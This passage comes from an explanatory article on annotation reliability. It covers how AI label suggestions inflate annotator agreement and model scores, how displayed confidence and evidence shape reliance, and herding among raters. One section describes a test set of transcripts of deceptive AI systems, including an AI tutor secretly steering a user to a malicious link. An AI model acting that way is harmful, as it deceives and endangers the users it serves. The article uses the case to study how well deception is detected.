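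| Case | Probability | Chance that the two agree |
|---|---|---|
| Both copy | a² = 0.25 | 1 |
| Only one copies | 2a(1 − a) = 0.50 | mq + (1 − m)(1 − q) = 0.68 |
| Neither copies | (1 − a)² = 0.25 | q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68 |

Overall agreement is 0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.76, and kappa is (0.76 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.52. The entire increase comes from the quarter of items that both people copied. Accuracy has not changed:

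am + (1 − a)q = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.80

With suggestions, the two annotators agree more often, but the label they agree on is less likely to be right. Without suggestions, they agree on 68% of items and are both right on 64%, so a label they agree on is right 94% of the time. With suggestions, they agree on 76% and are both right on 68%, which lowers that figure to 89%.

Agreement can rise while the labels get worse. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the annotators' accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.40.

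### Why the model's score rises

Developers often score a model by comparing its output with human labels. In the example, the model matches an unaided annotator on 68% of items, which is less than its true accuracy of 80%, because the annotator's mistakes count against it. An annotator who has seen its suggestions matches it whenever they copy, and on 68% of the other items:

a + (1 − a) × 0.68 = 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.84

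The model's output hasn't changed, but its score has risen by 16 points and is now above its true accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time would score 78% against an assisted annotator. The score doesn't always exceed the true accuracy, though. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 74% against an unaided annotator and 87% against an assisted one, so the assisted labels would give the better estimate of its accuracy. Berzak and colleagues' parsers and the language models tested by Schroeder and colleagues also scored higher against labels that their own suggestions had influenced.

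### Adding annotators

With more than two annotators, the usual coefficients average agreement over all pairs. Every pair in the example agrees on 76% of items, so a team of twenty would estimate the same inflated figure more precisely.

A majority vote doesn't solve the problem either. Each annotator is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 when the suggestion is right, but only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 when it is wrong, so the majority usually follows a wrong suggestion.

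| Annotators voting | Vote correct, no suggestions | Vote correct, with suggestions | Model's score against vote, no suggestions | Model's score against vote, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 68% | 84% |
| 3 | 90% | 85% | 74% | 91% |
| 5 | 94% | 86% | 77% | 93% |
| 25 | 100% | 83% | 80% | 97% |

Without suggestions, adding voters brings the labels closer to the truth and the model's score closer to its true accuracy. When voters see suggestions, adding more of them also helps at first, because the vote removes scattered mistakes on items where the suggestion was right. As the group grows further, the vote ends up matching the suggestion on almost every item, including those where the suggestion is wrong. A very large group would be right 80% of the time, like the model, and would score the model at nearly 100%.

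If each annotator copied the suggestion less than 37.5% of the time, most would still reject a wrong one, and a large enough vote would recover the correct label. The calculation also assumes that all items are equally difficult. On real data, the vote could fail on the hard items and work on the easy ones.

A model can score better against a majority vote than against a single annotator even when no annotator copies its labels. Nakamura and colleagues compared each language model's labels with those of individual human coders and then with the coders' majority vote. Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.08 on average, although the texts and the models' labels stayed the same. The columns without suggestions show a similar effect. Comparing the model's 68% against one unaided annotator with its 93% against five assisted ones therefore mixes the effect of voting with the effect of suggestions. Voting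 alone accounts for about nine of the 25 points.

### Patterned mistakes and the 0.8 threshold

Many language-processing researchers accept labels as reliable when kappa is above 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested this rule on simulated data whose true labels they knew. They created 3,000 items with five possible labels, added coding mistakes, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then tested the network on the other 1,000, comparing its output with both the faulty labels and the true ones.

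When the mistakes were random, the network was more accurate than its score on the faulty labels indicated, because it had learned the real pattern and its correct answers were sometimes marked wrong. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, which raised its score because the test labels had the same bias. If the data predicted the true label very well, the score was too high whenever kappa was below about 0.55. If they predicted it only weakly, the score could be too high even at a kappa of 0.8, so data that passed the usual threshold could still give a misleading score.

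In that simulation, a stronger pattern of mistakes lowered kappa, so a low value at least served as a warning. But when annotators share a suggestion, more copying raises kappa. In the example above, unaided annotators would have to be about 95% accurate to reach a kappa of 0.8, while annotators who copied 85% of the time would reach 0.82 with only 80% accuracy.

Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in annotators' disagreements. One of their checks is to take only the items on which two annotators disagree and test whether their labels are statistically related. This helps find a bias that only one annotator has, but it would miss a mistake that both copied from the same draft, because they agree on that item.

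### Housing comments and ambiguous videos

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between annotators on English social media comments about the housing market. The annotators labelled how concerned the writers were, which factors affected affordability, and what the writers thought made the situation better or worse. They first worked without a model, then corrected a language model's draft labels in a second round. Agreement was much higher in the second round, but how often labels were used and which ones appeared together also changed. The language model's own labels did not show similar shifts.

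The same people took part in both rounds, so a change of staff cannot explain the results. A difference in the comments is also unlikely to explain them, because it would probably have changed the model's labels too. But the drafts always came in the second round, when the annotators had more practice and may have developed common habits that would raise agreement even without drafts. If half of the annotators had started with drafts, the researchers could have separated the effect of the drafts from that of practice.

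Francis and colleagues conclude that the annotations converged and lost some of the annotators' subjectivity. This fits the results, but some of the differences that disappeared may have been oversights. Suppose a comment blames both interest rates and landlords, and one annotator records only the interest rates. A draft that lists both would bring this annotator into agreement with the others without suppressing a point of view. It would also make the landlord label more frequent, so a change in the label distribution doesn't prove that people gave up their own readings.

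In the video experiment by Gutiérrez and colleagues, 18 volunteers each labelled ten videos, five with a program's proposed segments and five without. Half of the volunteers started with the suggestions, which controlled for practice. Agreement between annotators was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without, on a measure where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. Task order is unlikely to explain this difference, but the difference is modest and comes from only 30 videos.

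In an early version of the paper, Gutiérrez and colleagues infer that the volunteers actively checked the suggestions, because accepting them blindly should have made their labels match the human consensus less well. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they report only that they observed no large overall shift away from that consensus.

Even this result is weak evidence against copying, since half of the people behind each consensus had seen the suggestions. Suppose three of the annotators in the earlier example copy half the time and three work alone. If ties count as half a match, the three who copy would match the majority of all six on 84% of items, and the others on 79%. Copying would therefore improve the match with the consensus. The nearly equal scores in the experiment neither show that people copied nor rule it out.

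### When the gain in agreement is real

Suggestions can also raise agreement by improving the labels. An annotator who has overlooked a word or pressed the wrong key may notice the mistake when the suggestion differs. This may explain some of the extra consistency in the Czech experiment by Mikulová and colleagues.

In other cases, people disagree about something that hardly matters. The volunteers in the video experiment marked where events began and ended, but their instructions said that frame-perfect precision was not the main goal. One person might mark the start of a fight at the first shove and another at the first punch. If a proposed boundary leads both to choose the shove, a model trained on their labels has less arbitrary variation to fit. A written rule would do the same, and annotators who never see the drafts could follow it too. Without such a rule, high agreement shows that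 people who see this program's drafts produce similar labels, but not that someone else could reproduce those labels from the guidelines alone.

Kappa can therefore rise from 0.36 to 0.52 with or without a gain in accuracy. Copying the suggestion half the time produces this rise with no gain. The same rise would occur if nobody copied but suggestions prompted people to correct slips, raising accuracy from 80% to 86% while the remaining errors stayed independent. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by calculating agreement separately for right and wrong suggestions.

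| | No suggestions | Copying half the time | Fewer slips, no copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Agreement on all items | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| Agreement where the suggestion is right | 68% | 82% | 76% |
| Agreement where the suggestion is wrong | 68% | 52% | 76% |
| Wrong suggestions that both annotators give as their label | 4% | 36% | 2% |

In the last row, agreement on wrong suggestions falls when people copy half the time, because one often accepts the suggestion and the other rejects it. If they copied 90% of the time, agreement would rise to 85%, nearly all of it on the wrong label. Researchers therefore need to compare the labels people agree on with reference labels made without the suggestions.

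An overall coefficient can hide a problem in part of the data. In a study that Artstein describes, four annotators rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 overall, but only 0.10 for the half of the replies in which the character avoided the question. The annotators could tell evasive replies from direct ones but did not agree on which evasive replies were better. Similarly, wrong suggestions may be too few to affect the overall coefficient much, especially if the model is good.

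When nobody knows the right answer, giving annotators suggestions from different models can again help show whether they are copying or just making fewer slips. In the example, two people who copy from separate models with independent errors would agree on 68% of items, the same as without suggestions. If suggestions only reduced slips, agreement would remain at 76% whichever models people saw. Real models share some errors, as Berzak and colleagues' parsers did, so people who copied from two such models would still agree more than unaided annotators. High agreement between people shown different models therefore does not rule out copying.

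Low agreement between the groups doesn't prove that the suggestions did harm, either. If one program marks the start of a fight at the shove and the other at the punch, each group may adopt its program's convention and label the videos consistently, with the two groups' boundaries only a few frames apart.

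## What displayed confidence, scores and explanations do to reliance

Copying a suggestion does little harm if annotators do it mainly when the suggestion is right. To help them judge whether it is, some labelling software also shows the model's confidence, its explanation or the sources it found.

### What a confidence figure can tell an annotator

A model's confidence is an estimate of the probability that its label is right. Developers can take it from the probabilities the model computes for each label, prompt the model for a number, or run the model many times and count how often it gives the same answer. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of labels with 70% confidence are right.

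Calibrated confidence doesn't always help an annotator decide which labels to doubt. If a model labels 845 of 1,000 items correctly and shows 84.5% confidence on every one, its confidence is calibrated but is the same for right and wrong labels. To help the annotator, confidence has to be higher on right labels than on wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

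Suppose the model shows 95% confidence on 700 of the items and 60% on the other 300, and both figures are accurate. It still gets 845 items right. An annotator who is right 80% of the time on both groups should accept the model's label at 95% and ignore it at 60%.

| | Right when the model shows 95% | Right when it shows 60% | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
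| Model alone | 95% | 60% | 84.5% |
| Annotator copies half the time | 87.5% | 70% | 82.3% |
| Annotator copies 80% of confident labels and 20% of unsure ones | 92% | 76% | 87.2% |
| Annotator copies every confident label and no unsure ones | 95% | 80% | 90.5% |

An annotator who ignores the confidence does worse than the model alone. One who uses it sensibly but imperfectly, as in the fourth row, still falls about three points short of the ideal. On real data the possible gain is usually smaller, because people also find many of the model's low-confidence items difficult.

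### Confidence labels and time to think

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied anchoring on a model's predictions by asking 479 people recruited online to predict whether students would pass a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, while the model had only seven of them. The model and people working alone were each right about 60% of the time, but they agreed on only 62% of the students, so each could in principle correct the other.

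One group worked alone and had 25 seconds per student. The other four saw the model's prediction. Two of these had time limits unrelated to the model's confidence. Another had 25 seconds when the confidence was below 75% and 10 seconds otherwise. The last group had the same time limits and also saw the model's confidence labeled "low" or "high".

The label helped a little on students for whom the model was wrong and unsure. People working alone were right about these students 61.8% of the time. With the same 25 seconds, people who saw the prediction were right 37.5% of the time, and those who also saw the label were right 43.8% of the time. The label therefore recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost by showing the prediction. Overall accuracy was between 61.0% and 61.9% in all five groups, since people gained on the model's correct predictions what they lost on its mistakes. No group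 saw the label with a constant time limit, so the experiment can't show whether it would work without the extra time.

The researchers also told participants that the model was 85% accurate, although it was right on only 60% of the test items. Some of the apparent anchoring may therefore have been reasonable trust in a false figure. The same thing can happen in a labelling project when a model's advertised accuracy was measured on easier data.

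In an earlier experiment with 47 people, Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of time alone. They reversed eight correct predictions, and participants rejected 48% of these when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25. The researchers conclude that time reduces anchoring, whereas Röseler and colleagues found no such effect in their four studies. But nobody in Rastogi's experiment worked without a prediction, and ten seconds is not long to read ten facts. The hurried participants may have agreed with the model because they had not yet found a reason to disagree.

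### Evidence with and without a verdict

In fact-checking, researchers can show people the evidence a model has found without showing its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a program that divides a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the confidence score. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, the program was right 87.7% of the time and individual paid raters were right 75.1% of the time.

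The program was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. The researchers then showed nine groups of raters different parts of the program's output and compared them with a tenth group that did not see the output. Each group had about 72 people.

Only the display of search results and quoted evidence, with no reasoning or verdict, significantly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the program's hidden verdict was right, raters with the evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters working alone. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

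Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the program was right, but where it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than people with no help. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the confidence as well didn't solve the problem. Raters also did significantly worse on the program's mistakes when they saw only a verdict and its confidence. The confidence on these sentences never exceeded 62%, so raters were following verdicts that came with a clear sign of doubt.

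The reasoning may have persuaded raters because it was a finished argument. Someone reading a list of quotations still has to work out what they imply about the sentence, while someone told that two quotations confirm the claim can stop once the argument sounds plausible, even if the verdict is wrong. Showing two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts removed both the harm and the benefit. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which contrasting explanations similarly made people follow fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones.

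The evidence may have been harmless partly because it was often sound. The researchers classified each case by the program's final verdict, and a program can reach a wrong verdict even when it quotes a good source. Fabricated or one-sided quotations could do much more damage.

Even the benefit of good evidence disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, those working unaided were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. On the sentences where the program was unsure, the evidence no longer significantly affected accuracy, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence significantly lowered it.

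### Two answers instead of one

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a display that might make people less attached to a single answer. It showed the language model GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The test used 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, in subjects ranging from reading comprehension to chemistry.

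| Model's main answer | Questions | People right without help | People right with two answers shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |

The gain on questions the model got wrong could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret the contrast between the rows as over-reliance, but the display did not make people less accurate on those questions, whereas the full display in the fact-checking study did. Only one of the two gains is significant, but that does not show that they differ. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the gap between them is about 12 points, with a margin of error of roughly 14.

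When the model was wrong, participants still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes correct. Participants who rejected the suggestions were right 29% of the time, but they may already have known more about the question, so the difference doesn't measure how much harm the suggestions did. In a closer reading of individual questions, people also seemed to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

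On the 122 questions, which were chosen because the model was unsure, the display raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. This was about the same as the model's accuracy alone, 37.7%.

### Confident mistakes

Displaying a model's confidence gives no protection when the model is confidently wrong. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini on transcripts of conversations and tasks in which an AI system might be deceiving its user. They calculated the model's confidence in 19 ways, and all of them had an AUROC of about 0.5 on these transcripts. The best methods reached about 0.8 on a mixed set of 191 questions. Recalibration could lower confidence that is too high on average, but it can't repair an AUROC of 0.5, because the right and wrong answers would still have similar confidence scores.

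A display can also show confidence on questions that are irrelevant to the annotator's task. In another of the study's displays, GPT-5-mini divided each problem into smaller questions, answered them, and marked its confident answers with a green badge. In one transcript, an AI tutor discussing gardening with a user was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model's ten questions covered matters such as weeds and ground cover, and none concerned the tutor's behaviour. An annotator could find every answer correct and still miss the deception. None of the final answers on deception were right with this method.

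### Scores on medical images

Specialists who read medical images have more knowledge to help them resist a display's influence than people recruited online. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. A program showed a confidence score for each finding and put a red triangle next to any finding at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw all this from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording their own answers, which they could then change.

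The triangle repeated what the number beside it already showed, but it still affected the diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the display from the start reported 20% of findings with a confidence just below 60% and 48% of those just above it, an increase of 28 points. Among those who answered before seeing the display, the increase was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. The triangle can explain little of this smaller increase, because these radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing it. The findings just above the threshold were probably also easier to see. The triangle therefore likely accounts for only the difference between the two increases, about 13 points.

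The radiologists also gave their own percentage for each finding. For the findings they reported, the average distance from the program's number was about the same whether or not they saw that number first. Anchoring on the number should have brought those who saw it first closer to it, so the simple mark seems to have mattered more than the precise score.

Radiologists who saw the display before answering agreed with each other more than those who answered first (kappa 0.55 versus 0.49), but were hardly more accurate (91% versus 90%). The program alone reached 94%. On the findings with the most reliable reference labels, those who saw the display first were slightly more accurate when the program was right and slightly less accurate when it was wrong. Those who answered first changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where the program disagreed with them. Recording an answer first helped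 them avoid some of the program's mistakes, but also led them to reject most of its corrections.

A much larger effect appeared when the suggestion used the same scale as the answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

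| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, notes that the researchers did not compare these results with unaided reading, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop the suggestions caused. But the three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right and differed widely when it was wrong, which indicates that experience helped people resist wrong suggestions.

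In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for bulging arteries with and without a program's marks, some of which were false. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when they read them without the marks, but 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

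Readers do not always follow a program's false marks, however. AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study led by Yan Chen in which ten readers interpreted 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial program. Among cancers the program had failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. But among normal mammograms the program had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. On one of these, where the program's marks carried scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when working alone, and two did so with the program.

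The low scores may have reassured readers, and so may the absence of marks on the cancers the program missed. Another possible explanation is that readers had become less inclined to call anything abnormal by the second round, when everyone used the program. They would then have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

After the 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested through the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. The experiments on fact-checking and on predicting students' results give little support for relying on displayed probabilities alone.

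Quoted evidence without a verdict is the best-supported of the displays described here for annotators who are new to a task, though that support comes only from fact-checking. Practised annotators may do just as well with no display. Inexperienced annotators are most likely to need help with difficult items, but wrong suggestions also misled inexperienced readers the most.

### Combining separate labels afterwards

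The best result in the table of 1,000 items came from a fixed rule that uses the model's label when its confidence is high and the annotator's label otherwise. A program can apply this rule without showing annotators the model's labels or scores, so they don't have to resist wrong suggestions or decide how far to trust a percentage. They label the items where the model has low confidence, and the project keeps the model's labels for the rest.

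Jain and colleagues raised accuracy from 87.7% for their program alone to 89.3% by using the majority vote of unaided raters on the 280 sentences the program was unsure about. They chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain may be slightly overstated. When raters in another experiment saw the evidence for the unsure sentences, the combined labels were 91.3% accurate. Some of those raters may have had practice from earlier experiments, and in the later round, combining the program with practised, unaided raters gave 90.3% accuracy. The evidence may therefore account for only part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%.

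Keeping the labels separate also lets a project combine them differently later if the threshold turns out to be too low or a better model becomes available, because the human labels are still independent. A label from an annotator who saw the model's suggestion already partly reflects the model's prediction, so combining it with the model's label counts that prediction twice.

The method works only if people correctly label some items that the model gets wrong, and the model's confidence identifies those items. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points of accuracy from it on 952 questions, or about four more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. On 8.9% of the questions, most people were right and the model was wrong. A rule that picked out exactly those questions would have raised accuracy from 69% to about 78%, but the model's confidence did not reliably identify them. Annotators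 would also never see the model's confident mistakes. In the example with 1,000 items, 35 of the 700 confident labels are wrong.

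## Herding when raters see earlier ratings

Even without machine output, annotators' labels can lose their independence when annotators see how other people rated the same item. Herding is the tendency of raters to move toward the ratings others gave before them.

Suppose an annotator sees that three colleagues have scored a comment 80 out of 100 for toxicity. Their scores are informative, since the colleagues may have recognised a slur that the annotator missed. Agreeing with them is also socially safer, especially if a supervisor judges annotators by how often they match their colleagues. And the number 80 may act as an anchor even if the annotator doesn't trust their judgment.

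*A normative theory of luck* distinguishes the first two reasons. People may set aside their own view because they think others know better, or because going against the crowd makes them uncomfortable. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are the classic example of this discomfort. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recall in *Social Influence among Experts* that some of Asch's participants admitted giving answers they knew were wrong, because they didn't want to spoil his results or anger the others in the room. Making ratings anonymous should reduce this pressure, but earlier ratings would still inform and anchor raters.

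### Informational cascades

People who care only about being right can still end up copying one another. Two papers showed this independently in 1992, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on what they privately know.

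Suppose raters decide one after another whether a comment breaks a rule. The comment is equally likely to break the rule or not. Each rater forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and the raters' errors are independent. Raters see the earlier labels but not the impressions behind them. A rater who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first rater has only their own impression to rely on. Suppose it leads them to choose the label "violation". If the second rater has the same impression, they give the same label. If not, the two impressions cancel out and the second rater picks a label at random.

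Now suppose the coin or the impression produced another "violation", and the third rater thinks that the comment is harmless. The second label is weaker evidence than the first, because it may come from a coin toss. Given the first label, the second rater would say "violation" 85% of the time if the comment breaks the rule (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) and 65% of the time if it doesn't (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). The third rater's odds that the comment breaks the rule are therefore

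(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.85 / 0.65) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1.31

The probability of a violation is then 57%, so the third rater should ignore their own impression and answer "violation". They would have given the same label if they had thought the comment broke the rule, so the fourth rater learns nothing from it and is in the same position as the third. The same is true of every later rater, so a hundred matching labels may reflect the impressions of only two people.

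If the first two raters disagree, their labels cancel out and the third rater starts afresh. With impressions that are right 70% of the time, the formulas in the paper give these results:

| | Cascade on the right label | Cascade on the wrong label | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 raters | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% |
| After 4 raters | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| Eventually | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |

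A majority vote among three raters who worked separately would be right 78% of the time, more often than an endless line of raters who see one another's labels. With 25 separate raters, the vote would be right 98% of the time.

Cascades are also fragile. Two matching labels at the start make "violation" about 75% likely, and later labels do not increase that figure. A rater who is right more than 75% of the time should therefore trust their own impression, and if the others know how accurate this rater is, a contrary label can end the cascade. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' analysis, a mistaken consensus does not last if people see their predecessors' private evidence instead of only their choices, because contrary evidence accumulates until people change course.

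The model assumes that raters calculate correctly, but real people tend to give others' opinions too little weight. This helps a labelling project in one way, because a rater who sticks to a 70% impression is slightly more likely to be wrong on that item, but their label still gives the project new information.

### Votes and download counts

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested herding on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. The experiment randomly gave some new comments a fake up-vote, gave others a fake down-vote and left the rest alone. The fake up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the comments' final ratings by 25% on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 5% of readers would normally up-vote a comment, 6.6% would after the fake up-vote. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) calls the result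 path dependence, meaning that a comment's rating depends partly on which votes came first.

The fake down-votes did not have the opposite effect, because other users tended to correct them with up-votes. Aral told ScienceBlog that people are more sceptical of negative influence. The site's users also liked to up-vote in general, which would help a comment recover from a bad start. The asymmetry may therefore be weaker where raters are less inclined to up-vote.

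Some of the herding came from changed opinions and some from higher turnout, as comments with a fake vote, whether positive or negative, attracted more votes. Turnout matters less in most labelling projects because annotators have to label every item they receive. The 32% is therefore a poor guide to how much a visible label would change an annotator's judgment.

A project normally collects its labels only once, so nobody can see how they would have differed if other people had gone first. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, solved this problem by running the same process several times in parallel. In two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the band and song names. The researchers randomly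 assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

In all eight worlds of both experiments, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than among people who saw no counts. Which songs became popular also varied more between these worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. The best songs, judged by their popularity in that group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

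Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of in a random grid. Some of the increase may reflect attention rather than opinion, because people are more likely to try a song at the top of a list. Annotators don't usually choose their items, so the experiment is only a loose guide to how large herding in labels is. Its method is more directly useful, because it shows why one group's agreement can mislead. Someone who looked at a single world would have seen participants largely agreeing about which songs were good, and could only have learned how much of that agreement was accidental by comparing it with the other worlds.

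*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the displayed popularity of the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best eventually regained their popularity.

### Estimates that converge

Songs have no correct rating, so these experiments can't show whether herding makes people less accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, used factual questions instead, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They divided 144 students into groups of 12, and each student answered every question five times in a row. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They sat in separate cubicles and earned money only for accuracy, so they had little social reason to conform.

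When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, while the students became more confident.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that individual students had become more accurate and earned more, which gives their confidence some justification. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted that individuals had improved but argued that the group had still become a worse guide to the truth. Both claims can be correct because of an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

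average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the estimates

Here both errors are squared distances from the truth, and the spread is the variance. Suppose the right toxicity score for a comment is 50, and three raters revise their scores after seeing one another's:

| | Scores | Average | Error of the average | Spread | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20, 50, 65 | 45 | 25 | 350 | 375 |
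| After | 42, 45, 48 | 45 | 25 | 6 | 31 |

The typical rater is now much closer to the correct score, although the one who was exactly right has become less accurate. The average is no better, and the correct score now lies outside the range of the ratings. This would help a project that keeps one rating per item, but a project that averages all three would gain nothing and would lose the disagreement that could have helped it identify a difficult item.

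The average that students saw could also be far from a typical estimate. For the population density of Switzerland, which is 184 people per square kilometre, the median first estimate was 130, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 2,644. Because typical estimates were too low on these questions, seeing a high average could move them in the right direction. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this explains a slight fall in the group error, so the result might differ for other questions.

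Later research found that influence can improve a group's average. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports reliable gains in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else. Their *Reply to Bruggeman* (2017) explains that the average can improve when accurate people give more weight to their own estimates. In the toxicity example, the average would have moved toward 50 if the rater who gave that score had kept it while the other two moved closer to it. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the result depends on how the initial estimates are distributed as well as on the structure of the network. Software that shows every annotator the first person's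 label gives that person unusual influence, so the gains found in decentralised networks may not apply to it.

### Expert reviewers

Teplitskiy and colleagues tested whether experts respond to other people's scores too. They asked 277 medical school faculty to review 47 research proposals and give each an overall score from 1 to 8. Most reviewers then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented the range and randomly placed it above or below the reviewer's own score, unless that score was near the end of the scale.

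Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of these reviews, nearly always toward the invented range and usually by one point. In a control group that saw only their own scores again, nobody changed a score in any of the 30 reviews. The process was anonymous, so social pressure probably explains little of the difference. But the experiment can't separate anchoring from a reasonable belief that other experts had noticed something. If the invented scores had been real, reviewers might have been right to revise more often than they did.

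Small changes in scores can matter when few proposals win. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that only two of the six winners would still have won if the revised scores had counted. Showing raters real scores would probably do less damage, because those scores would depend at least partly on the quality of the proposals.

Reviewers who had given very high scores lowered them 64% of the time, while those who had given very low scores raised them only 24% of the time. Reviewers with middling scores revised about equally often whether the other scores they saw were higher or lower, so this difference does not mean that criticism generally has more influence than praise. One explanation is that a very low score often reflects a specific flaw, which is still there after the reviewer sees that others gave higher scores.

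Female reviewers changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than male reviewers, and the most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs 24 percentage points less often than the rest. A group's scores will drift toward those of the members who change theirs least, which helps only if those members are more accurate. There was little sign of that here, since how highly cited a reviewer was had almost no relation to how close their initial scores came to the average of the other reviewers.

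Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first person to speak in a discussion sways the rest. Earlier studies had found that the first proposal predicted the group's decision, but in some of them the first speakers had chosen to go first and may simply have been more assertive. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore tried to assign the first speaker at random for 1,544 papers at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. For about half of the papers, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later invited the least favourable one to join. For the other half, they reversed the order.

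Many reviewers complied, and the most favourable reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. If the first speaker had swayed the others, the acceptance rate should have been higher in the first group, but it was 21%, compared with 25% in the second. This difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points lower in the first group to 1 point higher, so any herding toward the first speaker was probably small.

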